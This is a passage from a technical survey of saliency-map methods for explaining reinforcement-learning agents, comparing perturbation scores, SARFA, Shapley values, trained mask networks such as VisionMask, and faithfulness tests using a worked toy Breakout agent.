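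*Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that, apart from the smooth enlargement, a pixel's RISE score is the mean output over the masks in which that pixel is visible. Suppose each of the four regions in the invented agent's frame is visible half the time. When the ball is visible, it adds 2 to left's Q-value and the score counter adds 1.5 on average, so the ball scores 3.5. The score counter scores 3 + 1 = 4. The bricks and the background add nothing, yet both score 2.5, the overall mean. Only the differences from that mean are informative, and they are half the occlusion scores: 1 for the ball, 1.5 for the score counter, and 0 for the bricks and the background.

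The mean output also adds noise. By chance, some pixels are visible in more masks than others, but the formula divides by the expected number, pN, instead of the actual one. With 2,000 plain on-off masks and p = 0.5, the number of masks that show a given pixel typically varies by about 2 per cent. If the outputs are all around 15, like the state values in Seaquest, this variation alone moves the scores by about 0.3, whereas the gap between the best two actions there was 0.04. Dividing each pixel's total by its actual visibility removes most of this noise, as does subtracting the mean output beforehand.

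### SARFA

Puri and colleagues developed SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) because these scores respond to changes unrelated to the chosen action. In their main example, a chess position, Stockfish plays White and moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's own queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move look worse, so the earlier methods mark it. Removing a certain black pawn improves a different bishop move and leaves the chosen move as good as before. This changes the overall policy, so the method of Greydanus and colleagues marks the pawn too.

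SARFA deals with the queen by measuring the drop in the chosen action's probability. It applies a softmax to the Q-values and computes

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

where â is the chosen action, s is the original frame and s′ the altered one. A change that affects all Q-values equally gives Δp = 0. Puri and colleagues call this property specificity, by which they mean that the score is specific to an action. Zuo and colleagues use the same word for sparseness.

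To deal with the pawn, SARFA leaves out the chosen action and applies a softmax to the rest. It does this for the original and the altered frame and compares the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are equal and grows as they move apart:

D = Σ P′(a) · ln(P′(a) / P(a))

The sum runs over the other actions, with P for the original frame and P′ for the altered one. A large D counts against the feature, so the method turns it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

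K = 1 / (1 + D)

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either of them is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Masking the ball in the invented agent's frame makes all three Q-values 3 and lowers the probability of left from 0.67 to 0.33, so Δp is 0.33. With left excluded, the probabilities of stay and right change from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.5 each, so D is 0.12, K is 0.89 and the ball scores 0.48. Masking any other region leaves the probability of left at 0.67, so the bricks, the score counter and the background all score 0. If the score were the ordinary average of Δp and K instead of their harmonic mean, the background would score 0.5, because K is 1 when masking a region changes nothing.

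Anyone who implements SARFA should take the formula from the original paper. The appendix by Huber and colleagues prints K as the divergence itself, which reverses its meaning, so a feature scores higher the more it disturbs the other actions. With this formula, the ball would score 0.18. An object that affected only the chosen action, which is what SARFA is meant to find, would have D = 0 and score 0. For the score counter and the background, the formula would divide zero by zero. We can't tell from the printed formula what their program computed, but they published the code, so this can be checked.

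SARFA works with different kinds of alteration. Puri and colleagues removed pieces in chess and blurred the frame in Atari games. The computation required depends on the alteration the user picks. Removing a chess piece can make some moves illegal, so the calculation includes only moves that are legal both before and after the removal.

The softmax makes the score depend on the scale of the rewards. If we divide all the invented agent's Q-values by 10, it plays exactly as before, but the ball's score falls from 0.48 to 0.07. When Δp is small, K hardly matters, because the harmonic mean is close to 2Δp whatever K is. For a DQN whose best actions have Q-values 0.04 apart, SARFA may therefore do little more than measure the drop in probability. The formula also has no sensible interpretation for negative Δp, so the map doesn't properly show objects that count against the chosen action.

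### Why the methods disagree about the same agent

Every method in the table masks the same regions of the invented agent's frame with the same reference value, so all differences come from the scoring.

| Method | Ball | Bricks | Score counter | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, object saliency and LIME (Q-value of left) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| RISE (Q-value of left, half the regions visible) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
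| Greydanus and colleagues, actor | 2.5 | 1 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Greydanus and colleagues, critic | 1.2 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| SARFA | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every method except SARFA ranks the score counter as the most salient part of the frame. These methods measure changes in Q-values, logits or the state value, and perturbing the score counter changes these more than perturbing anything else does. SARFA measures how strongly the agent prefers left to the other actions, which perturbing the score counter doesn't affect.

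The actor formula exaggerates the score counter most. Measured by the drop in *left*'s Q-value, the counter matters 1.5 times as much as the ball, but by the actor formula it matters 5.4 times as much. The formula squares the changes, which gives more weight to large ones, and sums them over all the actions, which gives more weight to anything that moves every output together. The bricks make *stay* better and *right* worse. The agent takes neither action, but the sum includes both, so only this formula gives the bricks a score of their own.

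The rows differ mostly because they measure different things, and each is correct for what it measures. Someone who wants to know why the agent went left should use SARFA, or apply one of the other methods to an output with the state value removed. For example, RISE applied to the probability of left gives 0.67, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.48, with the ball well above the rest. Similarly, Huber and colleagues kept the blur used by Greydanus and colleagues but replaced the formula with the drop for the chosen action, which made the map depend much more on the weights of the network's output layer.

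### Frames unlike any the agent was trained on

Altering a frame can change a network's output because it removes information or because it makes the frame look strange. Anyone who interprets a perturbation score as a measure of missing information assumes the first cause. But the network learned from frames that the game can produce, so its output for a Pac-Man maze with a grey square in it may be hard to predict.

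The problem can be worse if the alteration looks like something familiar. Suppose the invented agent responds to a grey patch on the background as if it were more bricks. The patch then adds another 1 to the Q-value for "stay" and subtracts another 1 from the Q-value for "right", so the Q-values become 5, 5 and 2. SARFA gives the empty background a score of 0.29, more than half the ball's. Petsiuk and colleagues describe the same effect in classifiers, where an oval piece of a picture on a plain canvas can be mistaken for a balloon. In Breakout, a black patch over the wall looks like a hole that the ball has made, so the map partly shows how the agent would react to a hole.

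Blurring avoids hard edges but may not remove enough information. Petsiuk and colleagues found that classifiers could often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring it hardly changed the output. Blurring may make a score counter unreadable but still leave a ball visible roughly where it was. A low saliency score can therefore mean either that the region doesn't matter or that the agent could still tell what was there.

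Painting over an object in the background colour often gives a frame that could occur in the game. For example, a Pac-Man frame with one pellet painted over looks like a frame from after Pac-Man has eaten that pellet. But painting over a paddle in Pong gives a frame that never occurs. The result is also realistic only if the program paints over the object in every frame of the stack.

Huber and colleagues concluded that a perturbation map shows only how sensitive the agent is to one particular type of alteration, and that researchers must decide which types are meaningful for their purpose. They searched through 4,918 combinations of settings and found none that suited all their tests. An easy precaution is to make the map with two different reference values, such as black and random noise. If the ball ranks highest in one map and the background ranks highest in the other, neither map is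 very trustworthy.

### Redundant cues

Now suppose that the ball casts a shadow on the background, and that the network can locate the ball from either one. The ball's contribution of 2, 1 and 0 to the Q-values is then present whenever the ball or its shadow is visible, so masking only one of them changes nothing. Occlusion, object saliency and the method of Greydanus and colleagues all give both of them zero. The SARFA map is blank, although the agent would have no preference for left if both were masked.

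Real agents often receive the same information more than once. Greydanus and colleagues found that their Pong agent, while lining up a winning shot, attended to little besides its own paddle, not even the ball. They explained this by the game's determinism, which lets the agent predict where the ball will go. But they blurred only the newest frame, and the agent had a memory of earlier frames in which the ball was sharp. A low score for the ball in that map therefore means that the agent could do without seeing it at that moment, not that the agent ignores it.

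Methods that mask regions in combination can detect redundancy, because some of the masked frames lack both cues. With each region visible half the time, RISE gives the ball and the shadow 3.5 each for the Q-value of left, against a mean of 3. LIME's weights depend on σ. If all combinations count equally, the ball and the shadow each get a weight of 1, half of their joint contribution of 2. If σ is so small that only nearly intact frames count, both weights approach zero, because those frames rarely lack both cues.

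Shapley values also give the ball and the shadow 1 each. In half of the possible orders the ball is added before the shadow and gets all 2 points, and in the other half it is added after and gets none. This is better than a blank map, but it doesn't show that either cue alone would have been enough. The Shapley values would be the same if the network added 2 only when both cues were present. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) gives the example of a text classifier and the words "nice" and "good", where the Shapley values alone don't show whether the classifier needs both words or whether either one is enough.

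Masking one cue at a time does separate these cases, because each cue scores 0 if either is enough and 2 if the network needs both. Both kinds of score are therefore worth computing when two objects always appear together. One can also look for minimal sufficient subsets, which are sets of features that produce the output by themselves and contain nothing unnecessary. There may be several, and many programs return only one. For the agent with the shadow, a program that returned only the shadow would be correct but would leave out the ball.

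### What Shapley values for agents require and cost

The Shapley value of feature i averages its contribution over all sets C of the other features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here n is the total number of features, |C| is the number of features in C, and v(C) is the output when the model is given only the features in C. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in C come before feature i.

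With n features, there are 2ⁿ sets. The invented agent has four regions, so it needs only 16 values of v. An agent with 36 features needs about 69 billion, and calculating exact values for the 7,056 pixel positions of an 84 × 84 frame is infeasible. The user can instead treat larger regions as features, or sample. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) introduced a sampling method that avoids going through all the sets. One way to sample is to reveal the features one by one in random order, record how much each one changes the output, and average over many orders. With 49 regions and 200 orders, that takes about 10,000 forward passes per frame.

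Defining v(C) is harder, because a network can't run on part of a frame. The methods above fill the gaps with black, grey or blur. Outside image work, a common approach is to use values from other data points, which assumes that features vary independently and so produces impossible combinations. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, pointed out that this assumption was implicit in earlier studies of agents because they used SHAP, a popular software package that had it built in.

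Their alternative is to average over states that the agent really visits:

v(C) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) · π(a | s′)

The sum runs over all states s′, so the calculation uses no unnatural frames. Here p(s′ | s_C) is the probability that the agent is in state s′, given the visible features s_C, and π(a | s′) is the probability that it takes action a in that state.

One of their examples can be worked by hand. An agent is equally likely to be on any of four squares, arranged in two rows of two. Going north has a Q-value of 8 from either square in the lower row and 9 from either square in the upper row. Someone who doesn't know the agent's position expects the average, 8.5. If the agent is in the lower row, learning the row lowers this expectation to 8, whether or not the column is already known. The row therefore gets a score of −0.5 and the column gets 0. These scores explain only the predicted Q-value,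 not the choice of action, since the agent goes north from every square.

Averaging over real states avoids unnatural frames, but the map can then mark objects that the network doesn't use. Suppose the network ignores the ball's shadow, which always lies directly below the ball. In all the states that fit the visible shadow, the ball is in the same place, so revealing the shadow changes the average as much as revealing the ball does, and the Shapley value splits the credit equally between them. *MinShap* (2026) describes a related effect in statistics. In a chain of variables where only the last one acts on the result directly, the earlier ones get positive Shapley values although they add nothing once the last is known. Masking the shadow with black would show that the network ignores it. Whether this error is worse than the errors caused by unnatural frames depends on whether the user wants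 to know what the network computes or what information the agent's behaviour reflects.

The probabilities p(s′ | s_C) are also hard to estimate for images, because hardly any two frames in a recording share exactly the same visible pixels, which leaves almost nothing to average over. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) instead trains two additional networks. The first predicts the agent's action probabilities from a partly hidden state. It is trained on many states with different features hidden, so such states are normal inputs for it, and it learns the average that v(C) requires. The second outputs the Shapley values of all the features directly, so after training an explanation takes a single forward pass.

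Most of the computation goes into training. In three versions of Mastermind, with 24, 30 and 36 features, the network that estimates v(C) needed 1.1 to 1.3 million updates, and the one that outputs Shapley values needed a further 0.7 to 0.8 million. The number of updates did not grow with the size of the game. Beechey and Şimşek also tried replacing the first network's estimate with one randomly drawn state, which halved the training time and made the results more accurate in a small version of the game. If the agent goes on learning, the additional networks must be updated along with it. In their test, these networks fell behind the agent when they got only one or two updates for each of the agent's.

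The accuracy of the results is known only for small games. In a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error against exact values fell below 0.01. In the large versions, the second network learned to match the first one's estimates, but nobody can check whether those estimates were right. The largest version had 36 features, enough for a six-by-six saliency map. Beechey and Şimşek say that high-dimensional states remain difficult because the agent's recorded experience covers them only thinly, and an Atari screen is one such state.

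## Training a second network to draw the map

Perturbation methods hide pixels by a fixed rule, such as sliding a patch across the frame or drawing masks at random. Another approach trains a second network to choose which pixels to hide. This network takes the frame and outputs a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The agent sees only the pixels with high numbers. Training adjusts only the second network, until the agent acts on the masked frame as it did on the whole one. The trained network's mask is the saliency map.

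Zuo and colleagues argue for this approach because hiding one small region at a time ignores how regions work together. An agent shown only the bright pixels from a map made that way may well choose a different action. A trained mask avoids this problem more directly because each training step checks the agent's response to the bright pixels.

### Explainer, a mask for each class

In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) trained such a network, called Explainer, for image classifiers. It is structured like a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to an object. Explainer outputs one mask for each of the classifier's classes, so a single forward pass gives separate masks for "cat", "dog" and the rest.

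During training, the program merges the masks of all the classes that are really in the picture. It multiplies the picture by the merged mask m, and makes a second picture from the leftovers by multiplying by 1 − m. The fixed classifier runs on both pictures, and training minimises a sum of four losses:

L = L_c + λ_e L_e + λ_a L_a + λ_tv L_tv

- L_c is low when the classifier still gives the right labels from the pixels it can see.
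- L_e is low when the classifier is undecided about the leftovers.
- L_a is low when the masks are small. It also penalises a mask that covers less than a set minimum or more than a set maximum.
- L_tv is low when neighbouring pixels have similar values, which makes the mask smooth.

The λs are weights that the user sets. Stalder and colleagues note that without L_a, the network could output a mask of ones, which would hide nothing.

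Explainer's masks were specific to their classes. In photographs with a cat, the classifier gave "cat" an average probability of 73 per cent on the whole picture, 61 per cent through the cat mask and 6 per cent through the dog mask. With masks from RISE, the average was 50 per cent through the cat mask and 42 per cent through the dog mask. This comparison favours Explainer, because it was trained on nearly the same task and RISE was not.

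The masks also revealed patterns in how the classifier recognizes objects. The mask for "train" included the tracks, probably because most training photographs of trains also show tracks. One mask for "boat" covered a large area of water, but the other methods disagreed with each other in that case, so it is unclear whether the classifier relied on the water or the mask was wrong.

Explainer needs the correct labels for its training pictures, but an agent's frames have none. The obvious substitute is the action the agent took.

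### VisionMask, a mask for each action

VisionMask, the method of Zuo and colleagues, makes that substitution. It also treats each of the actions the agent didn't take separately, whereas Explainer merges the masks of all the absent classes into one. For an agent with K actions, the second network outputs K maps. Training on a frame s goes as follows:

1. The second network produces a map mᵢ for each action i.
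2. The program makes two altered frames from each map. One shows the marked pixels and the other shows the leftovers:

   sᵢ = s ⊙ mᵢ + r ⊙ (1 − mᵢ)

   s̃ᵢ = s ⊙ (1 − mᵢ) + r ⊙ mᵢ

Here r is the reference value.
3. The fixed agent runs on all 2K frames and outputs a logit for every action in each frame.
4. The program computes the losses, passes their gradient back through the agent to the second network, and adjusts the second network's weights.

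Let a be the action the agent took on the whole frame, and let z_ij be the logit for action j when the agent sees the frame through action i's map. Two losses deal with the chosen action:

L_pos = −(1/K) log [exp(z_aa) / Σᵢ exp(z_ai)]

L_neg = −(1/K) log [exp(z_aa) / Σᵢ exp(z_ia)]

Zuo and colleagues call the sum of L_pos and L_neg the contrastive loss. L_pos compares the probabilities of different actions when the agent sees the frame through the map for action a, and it is low when the probability of a is high. L_neg compares the logit of a across the maps for different actions, and it is low when that logit is higher through a's own map than through the others.

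The leftover loss is the negative entropy of the agent's probabilities p̃ on the leftover frames:

L_ne = (1/K²) Σᵢⱼ p̃ᵢⱼ log p̃ᵢⱼ

It is lowest when the agent gives every action the same probability. The area loss compares the average value of each map with a limit a_max:

L_area = (1/K) Σₖ |mean(mₖ) − a_max|

Zuo and colleagues want to limit only the maximum area, so that the map of an action the agent didn't take can be empty. But the absolute value in the printed formula also penalises a map smaller than a_max.

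### What each loss would produce alone

The table shows how the losses interact for the invented agent by giving their values for several possible maps of "left", using the Q-values as logits. The maps for "stay" and "right" are taken to be empty. L_ne here includes only left's map, and the table omits the constant factors 1/K and 1/K². Lower losses are better.

| Left's map marks | L_pos | L_neg | L_ne | Share of frame |
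|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.41 | 0.01 | −0.83 | 1 |
| Ball | 0.41 | 0.24 | −1.10 | 0.25 |
| Ball and score counter | 0.41 | 0.01 | −1.10 | 0.5 |
| Score counter | 1.41 | 0.09 | −0.83 | 0.25 |
| Nothing | 1.41 | 1.10 | −0.83 | 0 |

With L_pos alone, all maps that fully mark the ball do equally well, whether they mark or omit each of the other regions, so training does not push the network to leave anything out. Showing the bricks at half strength does slightly better, raising the probability of left from 0.67 to 0.69. A value of 0.5 for the bricks would then mean that the agent is more likely to go left when the bricks are half faded, not that the bricks contributed half as much as the ball.

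L_neg alone would highlight whatever raises the logit of left. It ranks the score counter above the ball, although the counter has no effect on the agent's choice. The actor score of Greydanus and colleagues has the same weakness because it also uses logits. Subtracting the average logit first would remove the problem.

L_ne alone would require left's map to include the ball and omit the bricks, but including the counter or the background would not change this loss. Zuo and colleagues warn that a map of the entire frame would satisfy both the contrastive loss and L_ne. That is true for an agent with no preference on an empty frame, but the invented agent still prefers right on an empty frame, so marking everything gives a worse L_ne than marking only the ball.

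L_area alone contains no information about the agent. A uniform grey map with the value a_max at every pixel would satisfy it perfectly.

Together the losses narrow the choice to two maps, one that shows only the ball and one that also shows the score counter. If a_max is 0.25, adding the counter lowers L_neg by 0.23 and raises the area loss by 0.25, so the best map includes the counter only if the weight of the area loss is below about 0.9. A user could easily mistake this effect of a training setting for a fact about the agent.

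L_ne does help with redundant cues. Suppose again that the agent can locate the ball from either the ball or its shadow. Marking one of them is enough for L_pos. But if the shadow is left unmarked, the agent still goes left when shown only the unmarked part of the image, and L_ne is −0.83 instead of −1.10. Training with L_ne therefore pushes the network to mark both, whereas masking them one at a time gives both a score of zero.

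The maps for actions the agent didn't take are harder to interpret. On a frame where the agent went left, no loss requires the map for "stay" to make the agent stay. L_neg favors leaving the ball out of that map, because the ball raises the logit of "left". L_ne favors including it, because the ball would make the rest of the image informative. The map is a compromise between the two losses, so it may not mark the evidence for staying.

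### Ablations on Super Mario Bros

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Zuo and colleagues did this with an agent that plays Super Mario Bros. In the tables below, "same action" is the percentage of test frames on which the agent still takes the same action when it sees only the marked pixels. Insertion and deletion measure how the action's probability changes as pixels are added or removed in order of importance. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

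| Losses | Same action | Insertion | Deletion | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive only | 96.7 | 56.7 | 23.7 | 24.0 |
| With leftover loss | 96.5 | 56.5 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| With leftover and area losses | 95.9 | 67.6 | 20.4 | 62.3 |
| With smoothness loss as well | 95.6 | 64.6 | 20.7 | 60.5 |

Nearly all of the improvement came when Zuo and colleagues added the area loss. Adding the leftover loss to the contrastive loss made no visible difference, but they didn't test the area loss without the leftover loss, so the two may still work better together. The smoothness loss that Explainer uses made every score slightly worse, and VisionMask leaves it out.

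The reference value also mattered:

| Reference value | Same action | Insertion | Deletion | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game background | 97.8 | 67.5 | 20.4 | 62.3 |
| Black | 95.9 | 51.7 | 16.8 | 28.5 |
| Average colour | 97.6 | 54.5 | 18.2 | 45.5 |
| Blur | 94.4 | 56.9 | 25.0 | 56.6 |

Using the background as the reference value gave the best insertion score, but black and average colour gave better deletion scores. The insertion and deletion tests also fill hidden pixels with a reference value. If that value changed along with the one used in training, the scores in the table reflect four versions of the test as well as four sets of maps.

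More seriously, the ablation results from Zuo and colleagues are inconsistent. Insertion was about 57 at area limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, but 67.6 in their other ablations. This unexplained gap is as large as the apparent benefit of the area loss or the advantage of background over blur. Their main results also give the Mario maps a sparseness of 82.3, not 62.3. The tables contain single figures with no range over repeated runs, so the ablations are better treated as suggestions about what to try than as measurements.

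The design of the second network also affects the map. Zuo and colleagues tried three segmentation networks on the same agent. Sparseness was 62.3 with DeepLabv3, their default, and 19.8 with UNet. With either one, the agent kept its original action on about 95 per cent of masked frames, so two very different maps can preserve the agent's action almost equally well. Segmentation networks are also good at outlining objects, so a sharp outline around an enemy may come more from the second network than from the agent.

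Using the background as the reference value takes some work for each game. Zuo and colleagues used the background colour of each frame for Super Mario Bros and Enduro, and a constant blue for Ms. Pac-Man. For Seaquest, they built a single reference picture from the empty sea and the background of the oxygen bar. Hiding the bar may then make the oxygen tank look empty, which would give the agent a reason to surface as well as removing information.

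### What a trained map costs

Most of the work is recording frames and training the network, before it draws its first map. Zuo and colleagues recorded 9,693 frames with their actions for Super Mario Bros, 10,000 for each of three Atari games, 16,670 for VizDoom and 19,925 for the driving simulation. They used 80 per cent of the frames for training. Ten training passes through the Mario data took about 40 minutes.

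The Mario agent has seven actions, so each training frame takes 14 forward passes through the agent. Ten rounds take about 1.1 million passes, as many as RISE would need for 540 maps with 2,000 masks each, not counting the backward passes or the second network's own computation. After training, the second network produces all seven maps for a frame in a single forward pass. It is therefore worth training to add maps to hours of video, but not to explain a dozen frames.

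A VisionMask network explains only the agent it was trained with. Explaining another agent takes a new training run and normally new recordings, and if an agent is still learning, its maps will become outdated. The method doesn't depend on how the agent is built, which is why Zuo and colleagues call it model-agnostic. But unlike a perturbation method, it needs access to the agent's weights, because training sends gradients back through the agent.

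The trained network draws a map without running the agent. It predicts which parts of the frame would preserve the agent's action, based on the frames it was trained on. If a new frame is unlike those, the prediction can be wrong with no visible sign in the map. A quick precaution is to run the agent once on the masked frame and discard the map if the action changes.

### Masks that carry the answer

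The second network takes the whole frame as input and selects which pixels to show. It could therefore predict the agent's action and encode that prediction in its selection, whatever the selected pixels contain.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed this happening in an earlier method called L2X, which trains two networks together: a selector that chooses pixels and a predictor that classifies the image from them. When the selector could pass on only one pixel of a handwritten digit, the predictor still identified the digit correctly 96.0 per cent of the time. One pixel can't contain that much information about a digit. The selector had recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position, and the predictor had learned to decode it.

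To detect the code, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on pictures with randomly hidden pixels, so it never learns the selector's code. Its accuracy on the same single pixels was 11.4 per cent, barely better than guessing among ten digits. They also proved that optimal joint training never selects more than one pixel when the picture fully determines the label, there are at least as many pixels as labels, and the method penalises each extra pixel.

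The proof doesn't apply to VisionMask, because the agent's weights are fixed and so it can't learn a code. Jethani and colleagues object to masks for fixed models because masked pictures are unfamiliar to the model, a problem that perturbation methods share. Training makes this problem worse than it is with a sliding patch, which triggers odd responses by accident, because a second network trained against the agent for thousands of frames can find and exploit those responses.

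Suppose the reference value is black and the invented game has a light background. The second network could hide the real ball and leave a small round piece of background visible where a ball would make the agent go left. The agent would see a light disc on black and go left, so the map would preserve the action but mark a place where there is nothing. If the reference value were the background, the disc would be invisible and the agent could not respond to it. This is a better argument for using the background than the insertion scores are, but it applies only where the background is uniform.

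A map can also hide information without any such trick. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, call an explanation encoding if the choice of pixels helps to predict the answer even for someone who already knows the values of those pixels:

P(answer | values shown, choice of pixels) ≠ P(answer | values shown)

In their example, a, b and c are coin flips with values 0 or 1. If c is 1, the answer matches a nine times out of ten, and if c is 0, it matches b nine times out of ten. The explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, so it depends on c but never shows it. Someone who knows only that a is 1 should give the answer 1 a probability of 0.7. Someone who also knows that the explanation shows a can infer that c is 1, and should raise that probability to 0.9.

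A game can have features like c. For example, a lamp on the invented agent's screen might determine whether the agent follows the ball or the bricks, and the reference value might make the lamp look unlit. A trained mask has to show the lamp when it is lit, because hiding it would change what the agent follows. Hiding an unlit lamp changes nothing, so the area loss pushes it off the map, and a reader who sees only the bricks marked won't learn that the lamp mattered. Fixing the agent's weights therefore prevents only half of the problem.

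Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on randomly masked pictures and trains the selector against that predictor. On the digits, it reached 93.8 per cent accuracy, and 86.7 per cent under EVAL-X. For an agent, the equivalent would be a stand-in network trained to predict the agent's actions from partly hidden frames, like the one Beechey and Şimşek trained to estimate Shapley values. The map would then explain the stand-in, which may use correlations that the agent ignores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) raises a similar objection to tests that retrain a model, because the retrained model is not the one being explained.

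REAL-X can also leave useful information in the parts of an image it doesn't select. In an experiment in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023), REAL-X selected 24 of a picture's 49 squares, but the other 25 were still very informative. The paper's own selector is trained to make the unselected squares less informative, which is also the purpose of VisionMask's leftover loss.

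EVAL-X can also miss encoding. In tests on text classifiers, Hsia and colleagues got the best possible EVAL-X scores from two simple schemes that encode the label. Puli and colleagues proved that an encoding explanation can't get the best possible EVAL-X score, but their proof is for a score that uses log-probabilities. Hsia and colleagues describe EVAL-X's metrics as accuracy and a related ranking measure, so the two results are compatible.

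The proof also covers only explanations of unlimited size. In the coin example, if an explanation can show just one coin, EVAL-X scores the encoding explanation higher than one that always shows c. Saliency maps usually have a size limit, and VisionMask's area loss imposes one. Puli and colleagues therefore propose another score, STRIPE-X, which accounts for how much the choice of features adds to the prediction. They used it to detect encoding in explanations that language models wrote for film reviews, which are quite different from game frames.

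Researchers can at least check the second network's map against a method that requires no training. If the map marks empty background, or omits an object whose removal changes the action, the network may be exploiting the way the agent responds to masked frames.

### Agents with attention built in

Some agents need no second network because they contain an attention layer. The layer gives each region of the image a weight, and the rest of the network receives the regions in proportion to their weights. Displaying the weights as a map takes almost no extra computation. i-DQN, a 2019 variant of DQN, is one such agent.

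The attention layer has to train together with the agent, so this approach can't explain an existing agent, as Zuo and colleagues point out. Someone could train a new agent with an attention layer on the same game, but the map would explain the new agent, which might play differently from the original. Saulières likewise distinguishes policies that are understandable by design from explanations produced after training.

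Attention weights are part of the agent's computation, whereas a trained mask comes from outside it. But the weights show only how much of each region the layer passed on, not what later layers did with it. If all the actions share one set of weights, the map also can't show why the agent moved left instead of staying still.

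## Testing whether the map is faithful to the agent

Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a real agent, so researchers can't check a map's accuracy directly. User studies don't solve this problem, because they may measure only how convincing the maps look, as Huber and colleagues warn. Researchers therefore change the agent or its input frame. They replace the agent's learned weights with random ones and see whether the map changes, or they hide and reveal pixels in the map's order of importance and see whether the agent responds as the map implies.

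### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

It makes sense to run the parameter randomisation test first, because it can rule out a method altogether. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced it for image classifiers. For an agent it goes as follows:

1. Compute the map for one frame with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map for the same frame again.
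3. Randomise the layer below as well, and continue in this way down to the first layer.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

If the map hardly changes when the agent's weights are randomised, it can't explain what the agent has learned, since an agent that has learned nothing gets nearly the same map. In another version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact to see which layers a map depends on.

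The usual measure of similarity is Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks all n pixels by score in both maps and takes the difference d between each pixel's two ranks. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Adebayo and colleagues also used SSIM, which compares local patterns of light and dark, and HOG, which compares the directions of edges.

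For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the maps were compared. After several blocks of layers had been randomised, the map still showed the outline of a bird, and ranking the pixels by absolute score still gave a similar order. When the ranking used signed scores, its correlation with the original ranking fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference value, and that difference follows the shapes in the picture regardless of the network's weights. The effect was strongest for pictures with an empty background. Many Atari frames have empty backgrounds, so a recognisable ball and paddle in an integrated gradients map is weak evidence that the agent uses either.

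Huber and colleagues ran the test on perturbation methods. As far as they knew, no one had done this before on any kind of model. They trained a DQN agent for each of four Atari games (Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout), and tested occlusion, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, RISE, LIME and SARFA on 1,000 states from each game. To calibrate the three similarity measures, they compared 100 pairs of randomly generated maps, and the average similarity was below 0.04 on every measure. They compared each new map with both the original and its negative and kept the higher similarity, so that a map with all its signs flipped would not count as changed.

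Most of the maps clearly depended on the learned weights, but the maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when only the output layer was random, even though that layer influences the agent's decision most directly. To find the cause, Huber and colleagues first replaced the blur with black circles, which made little difference. Changing the formula to measure the drop in the chosen action's Q-value, as described earlier, did help. The original formula therefore caused the problem, because it adds up the changes over all the actions.

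The invented agent shows why adding them up has this effect. Suppose we shuffle which action gets which number in its output layer. The ball now adds 0 to left, 1 to stay and 2 to right, the bricks add 1, −1 and 0, and the score counter still adds 3 to each. The Q-values on the whole frame become 4, 3 and 5, so the agent goes right instead of left.

| | Ball | Bricks | Score counter | Background |
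|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus, actor, before the shuffle | 2.5 | 1 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Greydanus, actor, after the shuffle | 2.5 | 1 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Occlusion for left, before the shuffle | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Occlusion for left, after the shuffle | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The actor formula sums the squared changes, so the total doesn't depend on which action each change belongs to. The two agents therefore get identical maps even though they choose different actions. Random weights also alter the sizes of the numbers, so a real map would change somewhat more than this one.

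LIME's maps for trained and randomised agents were very similar on HOG, but not on the other two measures. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the superpixels, which come from the frame and not from the network. All LIME maps of a frame have the same superpixels and therefore the same hard edges, and HOG measures edges. High similarity on one measure is thus a reason to look more closely, but not enough to conclude that the maps are unfaithful to the agent.

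Passing the test proves even less, since a map of fresh random noise would pass every time. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also suggests that random weights make a network less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients. If so, a gradient map may change mainly because of that noise. Huber and colleagues used the test only to identify methods that don't work at all, and a different test to compare the rest.

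### Insertion and deletion curves

To compute an insertion curve, a program starts with a fully masked frame, reveals the pixels in order of saliency, highest first, and records the agent's output after each step. For a deletion curve, it starts with the whole frame and masks the pixels in the same order. If the map is faithful, the output should rise early in the insertion curve and fall early in the deletion curve.

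The area under the curve sums up the result in one number. With outputs f₀, f₁, …, f_J after J equal steps, the trapezoidal rule gives

area = (1/J) Σ (fⱼ₋₁ + fⱼ)/2

where the sum runs from j = 1 to J. A large area is good for insertion and a small one is good for deletion.

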